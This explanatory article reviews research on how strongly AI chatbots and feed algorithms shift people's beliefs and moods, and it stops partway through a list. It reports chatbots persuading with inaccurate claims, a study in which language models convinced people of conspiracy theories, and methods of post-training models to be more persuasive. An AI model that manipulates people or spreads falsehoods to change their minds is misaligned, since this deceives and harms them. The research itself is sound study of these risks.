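# How far today's AI systems change beliefs and moods, and whether anger and low mood are their main effect

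## What does it mean for an AI system to influence someone, and how is it measured?

An AI system influences someone when the text it produces or the posts it selects change what that person believes, feels or does. Language models and recommender systems matter most here. A language model has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product that lets people converse with one. A recommender system chooses and orders the posts or videos a person sees on a service such as Facebook or YouTube. The ordered result is called a feed.

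A common view is that AI systems still have only a weak influence on people, and that their main effect is to make people angry or depressed.

### Where the two claims come from

The claim that AI has little influence is made most fully in work on elections. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators overestimated generative AI's effect on the 2024 election results. Their argument rests mainly on how hard persuasion is in general. Voters have loyalties that they often formed early in life, they are hard to reach in a crowded media landscape, and even human campaigners with enormous budgets hardly sway them. Simon and Altay cite Kalla and Broockman's pooled analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. If the best-funded campaigns have so little effect,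 using AI to write messages more cheaply should not have much more.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also suggests that language models may not improve on the most persuasive messages people can already write, and that messages for opposite sides may cancel out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sees little evidence that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* reports a similar judgement from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Both judgements concern how much AI is used this way, and it may still be highly persuasive even if few people have used it for that purpose.

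The claim that AI systems mainly cause anger and low mood developed around social media. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data scientist turned whistleblower, told American television that the company's feed favoured whatever drew a reaction, and that "it's easier to inspire people to anger than it is to other emotions", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage?* The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* makes the general claim that algorithms boost strong emotions, especially anger, because anger brings clicks and clicks bring profit. By December 2025 the idea was familiar enough that Oxford University Press made "rage bait" its word of the year. Its announcement, *The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait* (2025), also linked anger to low spirits, describing a cycle in which outrage draws engagement,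 algorithms amplify it and constant exposure leaves people mentally exhausted. A blog post, *Signal Boost Autumn 2025* (2025), mentions in passing that algorithms "install depression & extremism into our kids", as if readers would already accept this.

None of these people makes both claims, and they are mostly talking about different software. Simon and Altay write about material that AI generates, while Haugen spoke about the ranking of posts that humans wrote. The joined view therefore combines a claim about weak influence from generative AI with a claim about anger from feed ranking. Testing it means answering four questions: how chatbots affect beliefs, how chatbots affect mood, how feeds affect beliefs, and how feeds affect mood.

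The same AI system can affect a person's beliefs and mood differently. Someone who scrolls through disaster news all evening may go to bed gloomy with their political opinions unchanged. Someone who spends ten minutes asking a chatbot about nuclear power may come away much more favourable to it, with no change in mood. Whether anger is the main effect also depends on how large the other effects are. Anger could be the main effect even if every effect is tiny, and feeds could make people furious yet change their beliefs even more.

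Calling AI's influence "weak" also implies a comparison. In the newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI "can decisively out-persuade humans", based on four experiments with 6,923 people. This contradicts the claim that AI's influence is weak only if "weak" means weaker than a person's. An AI system could be more persuasive than every professional canvasser and still change few votes, if canvassers change almost none.

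People warned that AI would become a powerful persuader before today's chatbots existed. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) described several possible systems and gave odds for each, though Barnes called the numbers "very made-up". After talking to someone for as long as they were willing to listen, the most extreme system would have a 50% chance of becoming the source they trusted most, even though they knew it might be lying. Barnes gave a 15% chance that about $100 million of extra effort would make this system possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. The estimate was 30% for a companion bot as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and also 30% for an assistant that people trusted to filter their news.

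The reasoning behind them has held up better than the figures. Barnes thought that people probably exaggerated the persuasive effect of existing social media, and agreed that short messages from strangers rarely change anyone. On this account, the supply of personal attention limits persuasion. Friends and spouses seem to shift views far more than leaflets do, and software can supply hours of conversation. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, went further and warned that highly persuasive AI, once widespread, could contribute to humans losing control of their own future. They also gave reasons for doubt, including that an AI system has no body language or first-hand experience, and that people often distrust new technology. The weakness claim is about today's systems, so it could be true without refuting any of these forecasts.

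### Persuasion, manipulation, attitude and mood

Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as any change an AI system causes in its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check a conversational model called LaMDA for discriminatory language. He came to believe that the model was sentient, which nobody at Google had wanted. Most experiments measure more than beliefs, so it is more useful to define persuasion broadly, as changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication, by fair or unfair means.

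A belief is something a person takes to be true. An attitude is how far a person is for or against something, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating from 0 to 100. One can change without the other. Simon and Altay point out that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly change people's feelings about a candidate or their voting intentions.

A person's attitude can also differ from the answer they give in a survey. In 1953 work that Burtell and Woodside draw on, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues used "opinion" for the answer a person usually gives to a question and "attitude" for the inclination to approach or avoid the thing itself. Surveys record opinions, from which researchers infer attitudes. Barnes cautions that some professed beliefs are really ways of showing group membership. Such beliefs are probably easier to change than the ones people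 act on, and less consequential.

Mood is how someone feels over hours or days, and it need not be about anything in particular. Anger is usually shorter and has a target. Clinical depression is a condition with a set of symptoms that last for weeks, so a dip in mood after a bad half-hour online is not depression, although popular writing confuses the two. Researchers measure all of these chiefly by asking people to rate their feelings or symptoms. Dislike of people who support the opposing party, which political scientists call affective polarization, is also a feeling, but because it has a target, researchers can measure it on a 0-to-100 scale like any other attitude.

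Manipulation is harder to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts with the broad idea of getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. A good argument does that too, so philosophers look for a narrower definition. The thesis *Manipulation and Influence* discusses accounts of manipulation as bypassing or subverting reason, as pressure, and as trickery. On the trickery account, which is Noggle's own, the manipulator tries to make someone fall short of what the manipulator regards as the proper standards for belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential but rejects it. A working definition can draw on this debate without settling it: manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect.

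Suppose a chatbot makes eight true statements in favour of a tax on sugary drinks and mentions nothing on the other side. If the listener asked for the case in favour, this is advocacy like a barrister's, and the listener can check each statement and look for the opposing evidence. If the listener asked for a neutral summary, the same statements are deceptive, because they create a false belief about where the evidence lies. Fact-checking the text can't reveal this difference, because it depends on what the listener takes the chatbot to be doing.

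The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists the "guilt trip" among tactics that one could reasonably call manipulative. But a charity that describes a child with malaria and mentions the price of a bed net may also make the reader feel guilty, and that guilt may be a fair response to the facts. Suppose instead that the message tells the reader a stranger's death will be their fault unless they give within the hour. On the trickery account, this is manipulative because it makes the reader feel more guilt than the situation warrants. On the pressure account, it is manipulative because the guilt works as a penalty that the reader can escape only by donating. So we can't tell whether a message is manipulative just from whether it appeals to emotion or lists facts.

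Feeds pose a further difficulty for the trickery account, which requires a manipulator with standards in mind. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a hypothetical algorithm that steers people who fear an insurrection towards alarming videos and, possibly, the purchase of a gun. The engineer who built it expected it only to match people with things that already interested them. The viewers seem to have been manipulated, though nobody was trying to manipulate them. A definition based on how the influence works on its target, rather than on anyone's aims, can at least cover this case.

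### How a chatbot and a feed reach people

A chatbot writes its replies for the person using it. It can answer objections immediately, and it does not tire. Burtell and Woodside add that a system can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive. Someone may also have told it which side to take.

A recommender system influences people by choosing which of other people's posts to show them and which to leave out, rather than by writing or arguing anything itself. It usually chooses by predicting what the user will respond to. In The Independent's *Facebook whistleblower says company spreads hate speech for profit*, Haugen said that a person who scrolls for five minutes might see 100 items, which the software has picked from thousands.

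It is easy to mistake a change in behaviour for a change of mind. *Machine Manipulation*, a law review article, describes manipulating human behaviour as relatively simple for present-day AI, given how much data the platforms hold. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing people's preferences*, a sceptical post on a discussion forum, makes a distinction that such claims overlook, between changing what people do and changing what they want. If YouTube shows someone a channel they didn't know about, they may watch its next ten videos. Their behaviour has changed because they learned that the channel exists, but their preferences may be the same as before.

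### Control groups and two kinds of experiment

Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for the sugar tax at 43 on average, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate it at 55. The chatbot may not have caused the whole 12-point rise, since some people will have thought harder about the question the second time and others may have read something in the news. Researchers therefore divide people at random, give one group the conversation, and give a control group either no conversation or one about an unrelated subject. If the control group's average rises from 43 to 45, the effect of the chatbot is 55 minus 45, or 10 points. Random division means the groups differ only by chance in things like age, party and temper.

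Choosing a control is harder for feeds because every feed has some order. Researchers have to compare one ordering with another, such as newest first, or compare users with people who have stopped using the service. The first comparison measures the effect of the ordering, and the second measures the effect of using the service at all.

Most persuasion research uses survey experiments, in which recruited and usually paid participants read a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions. Bocconi University's *Persuasion at Scale* describes a large one, in which 24 language models wrote messages of about 200 words on American policy issues. The researchers showed these to nearly 26,000 people, with comparison groups who read human-written messages or none. Such studies can test many variations quickly, but the participants have agreed to pay attention, and researchers often measure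 the result within minutes.

A field experiment is a randomised study that takes place while people go about their ordinary business. Simon and Altay describe one in which about 1.7 million American voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. The average effect in such a study includes people who scrolled past without looking, which is much of the reason field experiments find smaller effects than survey experiments. If a message moves its readers by 10 points but only one person in fifty reads it, the population moves by 0.2 points. The survey experiment measures the strength of the message, while the field experiment measures its strength multiplied by its reach. Neither figure is wrong, but people who call AI persuasion strong tend to have the survey figure in mind, and people who call it weak tend to have the field figure in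 mind.

### What a 10-point shift amounts to

The same result can sound large or small depending on the unit. In the invented sugar-tax study, the control group ends at 45 and the group that talked to the chatbot at 55. Suppose ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 25. The SD is the typical spread of answers within a group. Here, about two-thirds of the control group lie within 25 points of 45.

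Dividing the shift by the spread gives the effect in SDs:

10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 SD

As a rule of thumb, psychologists often call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so this result sounds modest. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who talked to the chatbot will be more favourable about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect.

The same shift can be measured by how many people change sides, taking 50 as the line between opposing the tax and supporting it. The control group's average is 5 points, or 0.2 SD, below the line, and the bell curve puts 42% of people above it. The other group's average is 0.2 SD above the line, which puts 58% of people above it. Support has gone from a minority to a clear majority. If everyone moved by the same 10 points, the people who changed sides are those who would otherwise have rated the tax between 40 and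 50.

The three figures sound so different because each leaves something out. Points measure how far people moved, but not how far apart they were to begin with. SDs account for that spread, but don't show where the dividing line falls. The number of people who change sides depends almost entirely on how many started near that line. If the public were split into two camps, half at 15 and half at 85, the SD would be 35 and a 10-point shift would be 0.29 SD. Nobody would change sides, because the opponents would move only from 15 to 25.

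News reports can blur these units. Bocconi University's account gives the average effect of one AI-written message as 5.77 "percentage points". This figure is a distance along a rating scale, but a reader could easily take it to mean that about six people in every hundred changed their minds.

An average can also mislead because it does not show how the change is distributed. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. The difference may not matter much for a tax poll, but it matters for mood. A feed that slightly lowered everyone's mood would be a different problem from one that made a few users seriously ill and left most unaffected.

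Mood studies use questionnaires that differ in length and scoring, so they usually report results in standard deviations (SDs), the only practical unit for comparing them with results on attitudes. The comparison is still rough, because changes of the same size can differ in importance. A 0.1 SD rise in depression symptoms across a whole country would alarm public health officials, but a 0.1 SD shift in opinion on a sugar tax would go almost unnoticed.

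## How much can one conversation with a chatbot change a person's mind?

The most demanding test so far comes from the four experiments behind Clark's claim that AI can out-persuade humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), funded by the UK AI Security Institute, covers 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, collected between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The persuader was either a human or a leading language model, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. People in the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject instead.

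In the first two experiments, the chatbots moved people about 14 points further towards the proposal than the control conversation did. This is a large effect for political persuasion, although the researchers measured it immediately afterwards, in paid participants.

### Chatbots against paid and practised humans

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who could match the chatbots at persuasion. They started with 132 members of the British public from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. They also held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people spent three weeks competing to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the chatbots. They then recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals for the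 contest and had three weeks to prepare. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The debaters and the tournament's top performers earned a bonus on every conversation, which would have reached £15 for someone as persuasive as the chatbots. The table shows each group's average effect relative to the control group.

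| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | £12 an hour and a £10 bonus for the best tenth; no preparation | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour and prizes of up to £1,000; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 extra per conversation and prizes of up to £1,000; three hours of practice | 7.2 |
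| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 extra per conversation and prizes of up to £1,000; eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 extra per conversation and prizes of up to £1,000; eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| Chatbots (first two experiments) | | 13.9 |

In the first experiment, the chatbots beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points. Pooling the chatbots' results from all three experiments reduces the lead to 4.6 points, still far more than chance would explain. Participants may have shifted their answers a little to please the researchers, but people who talked to a human had the same reason to do so. This could inflate both effects without explaining the gap between them.

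A few people might be far more persuasive than average, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader. None of the 318 estimates was higher than the chatbots' average, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points. The method pulls each person's score towards their group's average, because luck has a large effect on scores based on only a handful of conversations. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the chatbots' average, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would produce if every person were exactly as persuasive as the chatbots.

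Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to a chatbot ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group. Some people change sides after any conversation, so the difference between these percentages is more informative than the 48% alone.

The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. Of the debaters, 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them talk to the chatbot that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the chatbot would have written there. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance, and were still 4.1 points behind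 the chatbot.

### Why length and speed mattered

The chatbots had an obvious advantage in speed and length. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a chatbot produced 294 words in under a second. Over a whole conversation, a chatbot wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the chatbots write like the debaters. They told the models to keep messages to about 50 words, adjusted the instruction daily to keep the average close to the debaters', and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. These chatbots tied with the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way, while the unrestricted chatbots in the same experiment did 4.2 points better. Both kinds of chatbot had about the same number of exchanges per conversation, so the unrestricted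 ones didn't do better by keeping people talking for longer.

The researchers' explanation is that length and speed allow persuaders to include more facts. They used software to count each persuader's fact-checkable claims, such as "Mexico introduced a tax on sugary drinks in 2014". The unrestricted chatbots made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between chatbots and humans.

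Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the chatbots were restricted, ratings of the arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

The number of claims explains the debaters' results less well. Coaching raised their count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three claims to between four and five. The restricted chatbots made about 12 claims, yet were no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they did something else well that counting claims doesn't measure.

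The researchers randomly assigned the limits on length and speed, so we can be confident that those limits made the chatbots less persuasive. The evidence about the number of claims is weaker, because the researchers didn't randomly assign it and the 89% figure describes only 13 group averages. Even if the number of claims does matter, it isn't clear why. Each claim might persuade people a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each claim.

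The last possibility is worrying because participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

A common objection to these experiments is that they used only text, which slowed the humans down. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people usually speak at around 150. Talking aloud would let a human make several times as many claims, while a chatbot could go no faster than its listener could follow. The gap between them might therefore be smaller in speech, although Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies found only small gains from using video instead of text in political messages. The typing rules may also have held the humans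 back a little, because they couldn't paste in prepared answers or start writing while they waited for a reply, as a campaign worker could.

The human persuaders were also all strangers to the people they talked to, so they had none of the influence that Barnes attributed to friends and spouses. The fact that a chatbot persuaded people better than a world-champion debater doesn't show that it could persuade them better than a friend or relative.

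### A donation of real money

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, each talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to a chatbot about something unrelated. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

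Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers is based on these figures. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between Claude and the canvassers is much more certain, with a plausible range of about 11p to 18p. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

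These results make it harder to argue that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because doing so meant giving up money. But they gave up at most a pound, which the researchers had just given them. A monthly direct debit from someone's own bank account would be much harder to obtain. The canvassers were probably also working in an unfamiliar way, since most of their 10,000 earlier conversations are likely to have been spoken.

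### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

People usually know much more about a presidential candidate than about a policy proposal, and they have often already chosen a side. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could still change voters' minds. They studied 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Participants rated their preference between two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for one of them.

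Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 2.9 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 14 points, because Lin and colleagues compared two chatbots arguing for opposing sides, so each figure combines two effects. In Canada, the chatbot supporting Mark Carney moved people 4.6 points towards him, and the one supporting Pierre Poilievre moved people 5.2 points towards him. In Poland, each chatbot moved people about 5.2 points. A single conversation therefore shifted Canadian and Polish voters by about 5 points on average, and American voters by less than 2.

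Neither side's chatbot clearly did better in the United States. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised the share for Trump by 1.4. The margins of error overlap a good deal. In their correspondence with reviewers, which the journal published under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers described the pro-Trump chatbot as "directionally less effective", meaning that its estimated effect was smaller but they could not rule out chance as the reason.

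The chatbots shifted preferences mainly among people who supported the other candidate, since their preferences had further to shift. Among people who already supported the chatbot's candidate, they mostly increased the stated likelihood of voting. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one rated themselves 2.4 points more likely. These increases were small partly because at least half of each group had already put their chance of voting at 100%.

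Lin and colleagues suggested that the American effect was so small because voters had already heard a lot about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Shortly before the same election, they recruited 501 people in Massachusetts to discuss a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among people without a strong view, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure and those who talked to one arguing against it ended up 22.7 points apart. Strong opponents became 14.8 points more favourable than a control group, and strong supporters became 5.6 points less favourable. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chatbots could clearly change Americans' views. Americans seem to have been harder to persuade on a subject they already knew well.

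Facts mattered here too. When Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to argue without facts or evidence, the gap between the two sides fell to about 4 points in Canada and about 2 in Poland. In Poland, they also told some chatbots to use arguments with broad appeal instead of tailoring them to the individual, which made no significant difference.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that someone who agrees to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. The researchers accepted this, and added that a real campaign would struggle to get the other side's supporters, who moved most, to talk to its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues partly answer the objection with experiments in which the chatbots' advantage over humans was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, including groups defined by age and politics. But everyone in those subgroups had volunteered,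 and no statistical adjustment can show how people who would never have opened the chat would have responded.

Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have made them more guarded or more inclined to give the answer the researchers seemed to want. Knowing that a machine wrote a message doesn't seem to protect people much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Suspicion about a chatbot's politics may offer more protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about economic questions on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read a warning that it had learned from data skewed towards the opposing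 party.

### Campaign advertisements and earlier ties

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with advertisements, which political campaigns already use. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 Americans and asked about two policies, one of which would let illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for this policy, some talked to one of four chatbots, and others watched an unrelated video.

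The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Even the least persuasive chatbot, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8.

The other policy was a $15 minimum wage, which the chatbots argued against. Here a software fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers estimated the advertisement's effect from an earlier survey, adjusting for differences between the two sets of participants. The estimate was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to the two surveys.

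A second experiment, with 6,157 people in November 2025, tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not include an advertisement. Across the seven models in the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. The researchers also told models to persuade with information, the instruction that had worked best in a 2025 *Science* study of 19 models. In the first experiment, this made no difference overall, but it made GPT-4.1 noticeably less persuasive. So telling a model to use more information doesn't always make it more persuasive, even if claims are important.

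People spent much more time with the chatbots than with the advertisements. The typical chat had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, while nobody watched the video for more than a minute. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from that extra attention, which a campaign could not count on getting from voters at home.

The advertisement's effect is also suspiciously large next to the average of zero that Kalla and Broockman found for real campaigns. The comparison isn't exact, because voters already know the candidates in a general election, but the survey setting probably inflated the effects of both the advertisement and the chatbots. The finding about which of the two had the larger effect is more reliable than the estimated size of either effect.

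Earlier research had found no such lead for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 SD in favour of the models, which is negligible and well within the margin of error. But the individual results varied much more than chance would explain, so AI may have done better in some studies and worse in others.

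Several differences help explain why newer studies have found that AI has a lead over humans. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, so the models they covered ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons they collected used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five of those seven used messages shorter than 200 words. A short message gives a language model no chance to use its speed or make many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues' restricted chatbots also tied with humans, so one would expect a tie in short messages even if the models had been far better at long conversations.

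Hölbling and colleagues found some support for this in their own data. When they analysed model type, subject and format together, AI's advantage over humans was about half a standard deviation larger in conversations than in single messages. They warned against relying on this figure because they had estimated several effects from only 12 results. When they analysed format alone, the difference was not significant.

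*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an early study using GPT-4-era models, found that neither interactive exchanges nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. So the conversational format can't be the whole explanation for chatbots' persuasiveness, and the models themselves have probably improved.

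The best evidence of improvement comes from Chen and colleagues. Their earlier study, which supplied two of Hölbling and colleagues' 12 results, found no significant difference between an older Claude model and campaign advertisements. In a very similar survey, their later study found that newer models persuaded people more than the advertisements did. A change in the models is the most natural explanation, because much of the set-up stayed the same, but the instructions and participants also changed somewhat and may also have contributed.

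### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories, even among people who seemed deeply committed to them, and that the change was still present two months later. Such believers should be among the hardest people to persuade if, as many psychologists have argued, people with strong political motives ignore facts that contradict them. Pennycook and Rand also led the election experiments, and their team compared the two sets of results in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The effect on conspiracy beliefs was similar in size to the effects in Canada, Poland and Massachusetts, and about ten times as large as the effect in the American presidential election.

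That was encouraging, because the chatbot had presented real evidence and people had responded to it. But Costello and colleagues later reversed the task and reported the result in the title of their 2026 paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The person who writes a chatbot's instructions can apparently choose whether it weakens or strengthens people's belief in conspiracies.

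The election experiments gave similar results. The pro-Trump chatbot made more inaccurate statements than the pro-Harris one, but Lin and colleagues found no association between a conversation's accuracy and its persuasiveness. They didn't deliberately vary the accuracy, so they could not say whether lying would have made a chatbot more or less persuasive.

### What is left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back. Of those who had discussed policy proposals, 2,782 rated them again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later,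 neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

In the sugar-tax example, a 12.9-point shift would raise support from 42% to about 62%, and a 1.9-point shift would raise it to about 45%.

The effect on American voters faded in a similar way. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained after 41 days. Each chatbot had initially shifted preferences by less than 2 points, so the remaining effect was less than 1 point.

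Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the surviving 1.9 points are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, since few people would keep up a polite answer for ten months. This is a good argument for the part that survived, but it doesn't apply to the other 11 points. Some of that loss must be due to forgetting or to other things people read and heard in the meantime, though some of those points may never have reflected a real change of mind. The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up. The chatbots' lead over humans did remain when the researchers allowed for the people who didn't return.

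The chatbots' effect did not fade faster than the humans'. The chatbots kept 14% of their original effect and the humans 5%, although both shares are too uncertain to show that AI's influence lasts longer. Faster fading would be expected if the chatbots' long, rapid messages had produced shallower agreement than the humans' slower ones by leaving people less time to think of objections.

All these figures describe the effect that remains after a single conversation, usually about a quarter of an hour long. Many people now talk to chatbots every day, and a second or third conversation might restore an effect that has faded, or strengthen it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question for future research.

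## Do chatbots persuade with facts or with emotion?

In experiments so far, chatbots told to argue with facts were more persuasive than chatbots told to use stories or moral appeals, although the most persuasive conversations also contained the most false claims. Telling a chatbot to use tactics such as fear and guilt usually made little difference. These results suggest that chatbots don't change people's minds mainly by frightening or angering them. If they did, it would be hard to separate AI's effect on beliefs from its effect on mood.

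### Eight ways to argue

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg led it, with Tappin and other colleagues, before the contest with debaters and canvassers. It tested 19 models in three experiments with 76,977 participants in total, although many people took part more than once. As in the later contest, British adults rated a political statement before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for one side. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

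The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the information instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Two others drew on the idea that people respond to feelings and values. One was to use personal stories, and the other, called moral reframing, was to link the chatbot's case to values the person already held. The deep canvassing instruction, named after a method of doorstep campaigning, was to draw out the person's own views at length before arguing. The remaining three were to show that other people agreed, to borrow techniques from debates in the British Parliament, and to choose freely among all these strategies.

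Chatbots told only to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points, and those told to persuade with information moved them 10.6. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by about 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

This is further evidence against the theory that political loyalties make people ignore facts, and here facts persuaded people more than appeals to their values did. But a story about personal experience may be less convincing when a machine tells it, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these strategies might work better when humans use them. None of the eight instructions told the chatbot simply to frighten, anger or shame people, so the study can't show how well those tactics work.

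Factual claims can also provoke emotion. "Burglaries in your town doubled last year" is a checkable claim, and it may scare the reader. Counting such claims can't show whether they persuaded people by informing or alarming them.

The researchers counted the claims in each conversation using a language model whose counts agreed closely with those of human fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 more points of persuasion. When told to use information, the version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across combinations of model, training and instruction, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

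This is stronger evidence than the comparison of group averages in the 2026 contest, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions that changed the number of claims. It still isn't conclusive, because an instruction to use facts may also make a chatbot sound more confident or expert, and either could persuade people. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.99.

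### How to train a model to be more persuasive

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers shape its behaviour through further training, called post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of using post-training to make models more persuasive. Both relied on earlier conversations in which the researchers had measured how much each person's opinion changed.

The simpler method was to train models to imitate the replies in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised persuasiveness by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

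The second method used a separate model to choose the replies:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations, each with a record of the person's opinion before and after.
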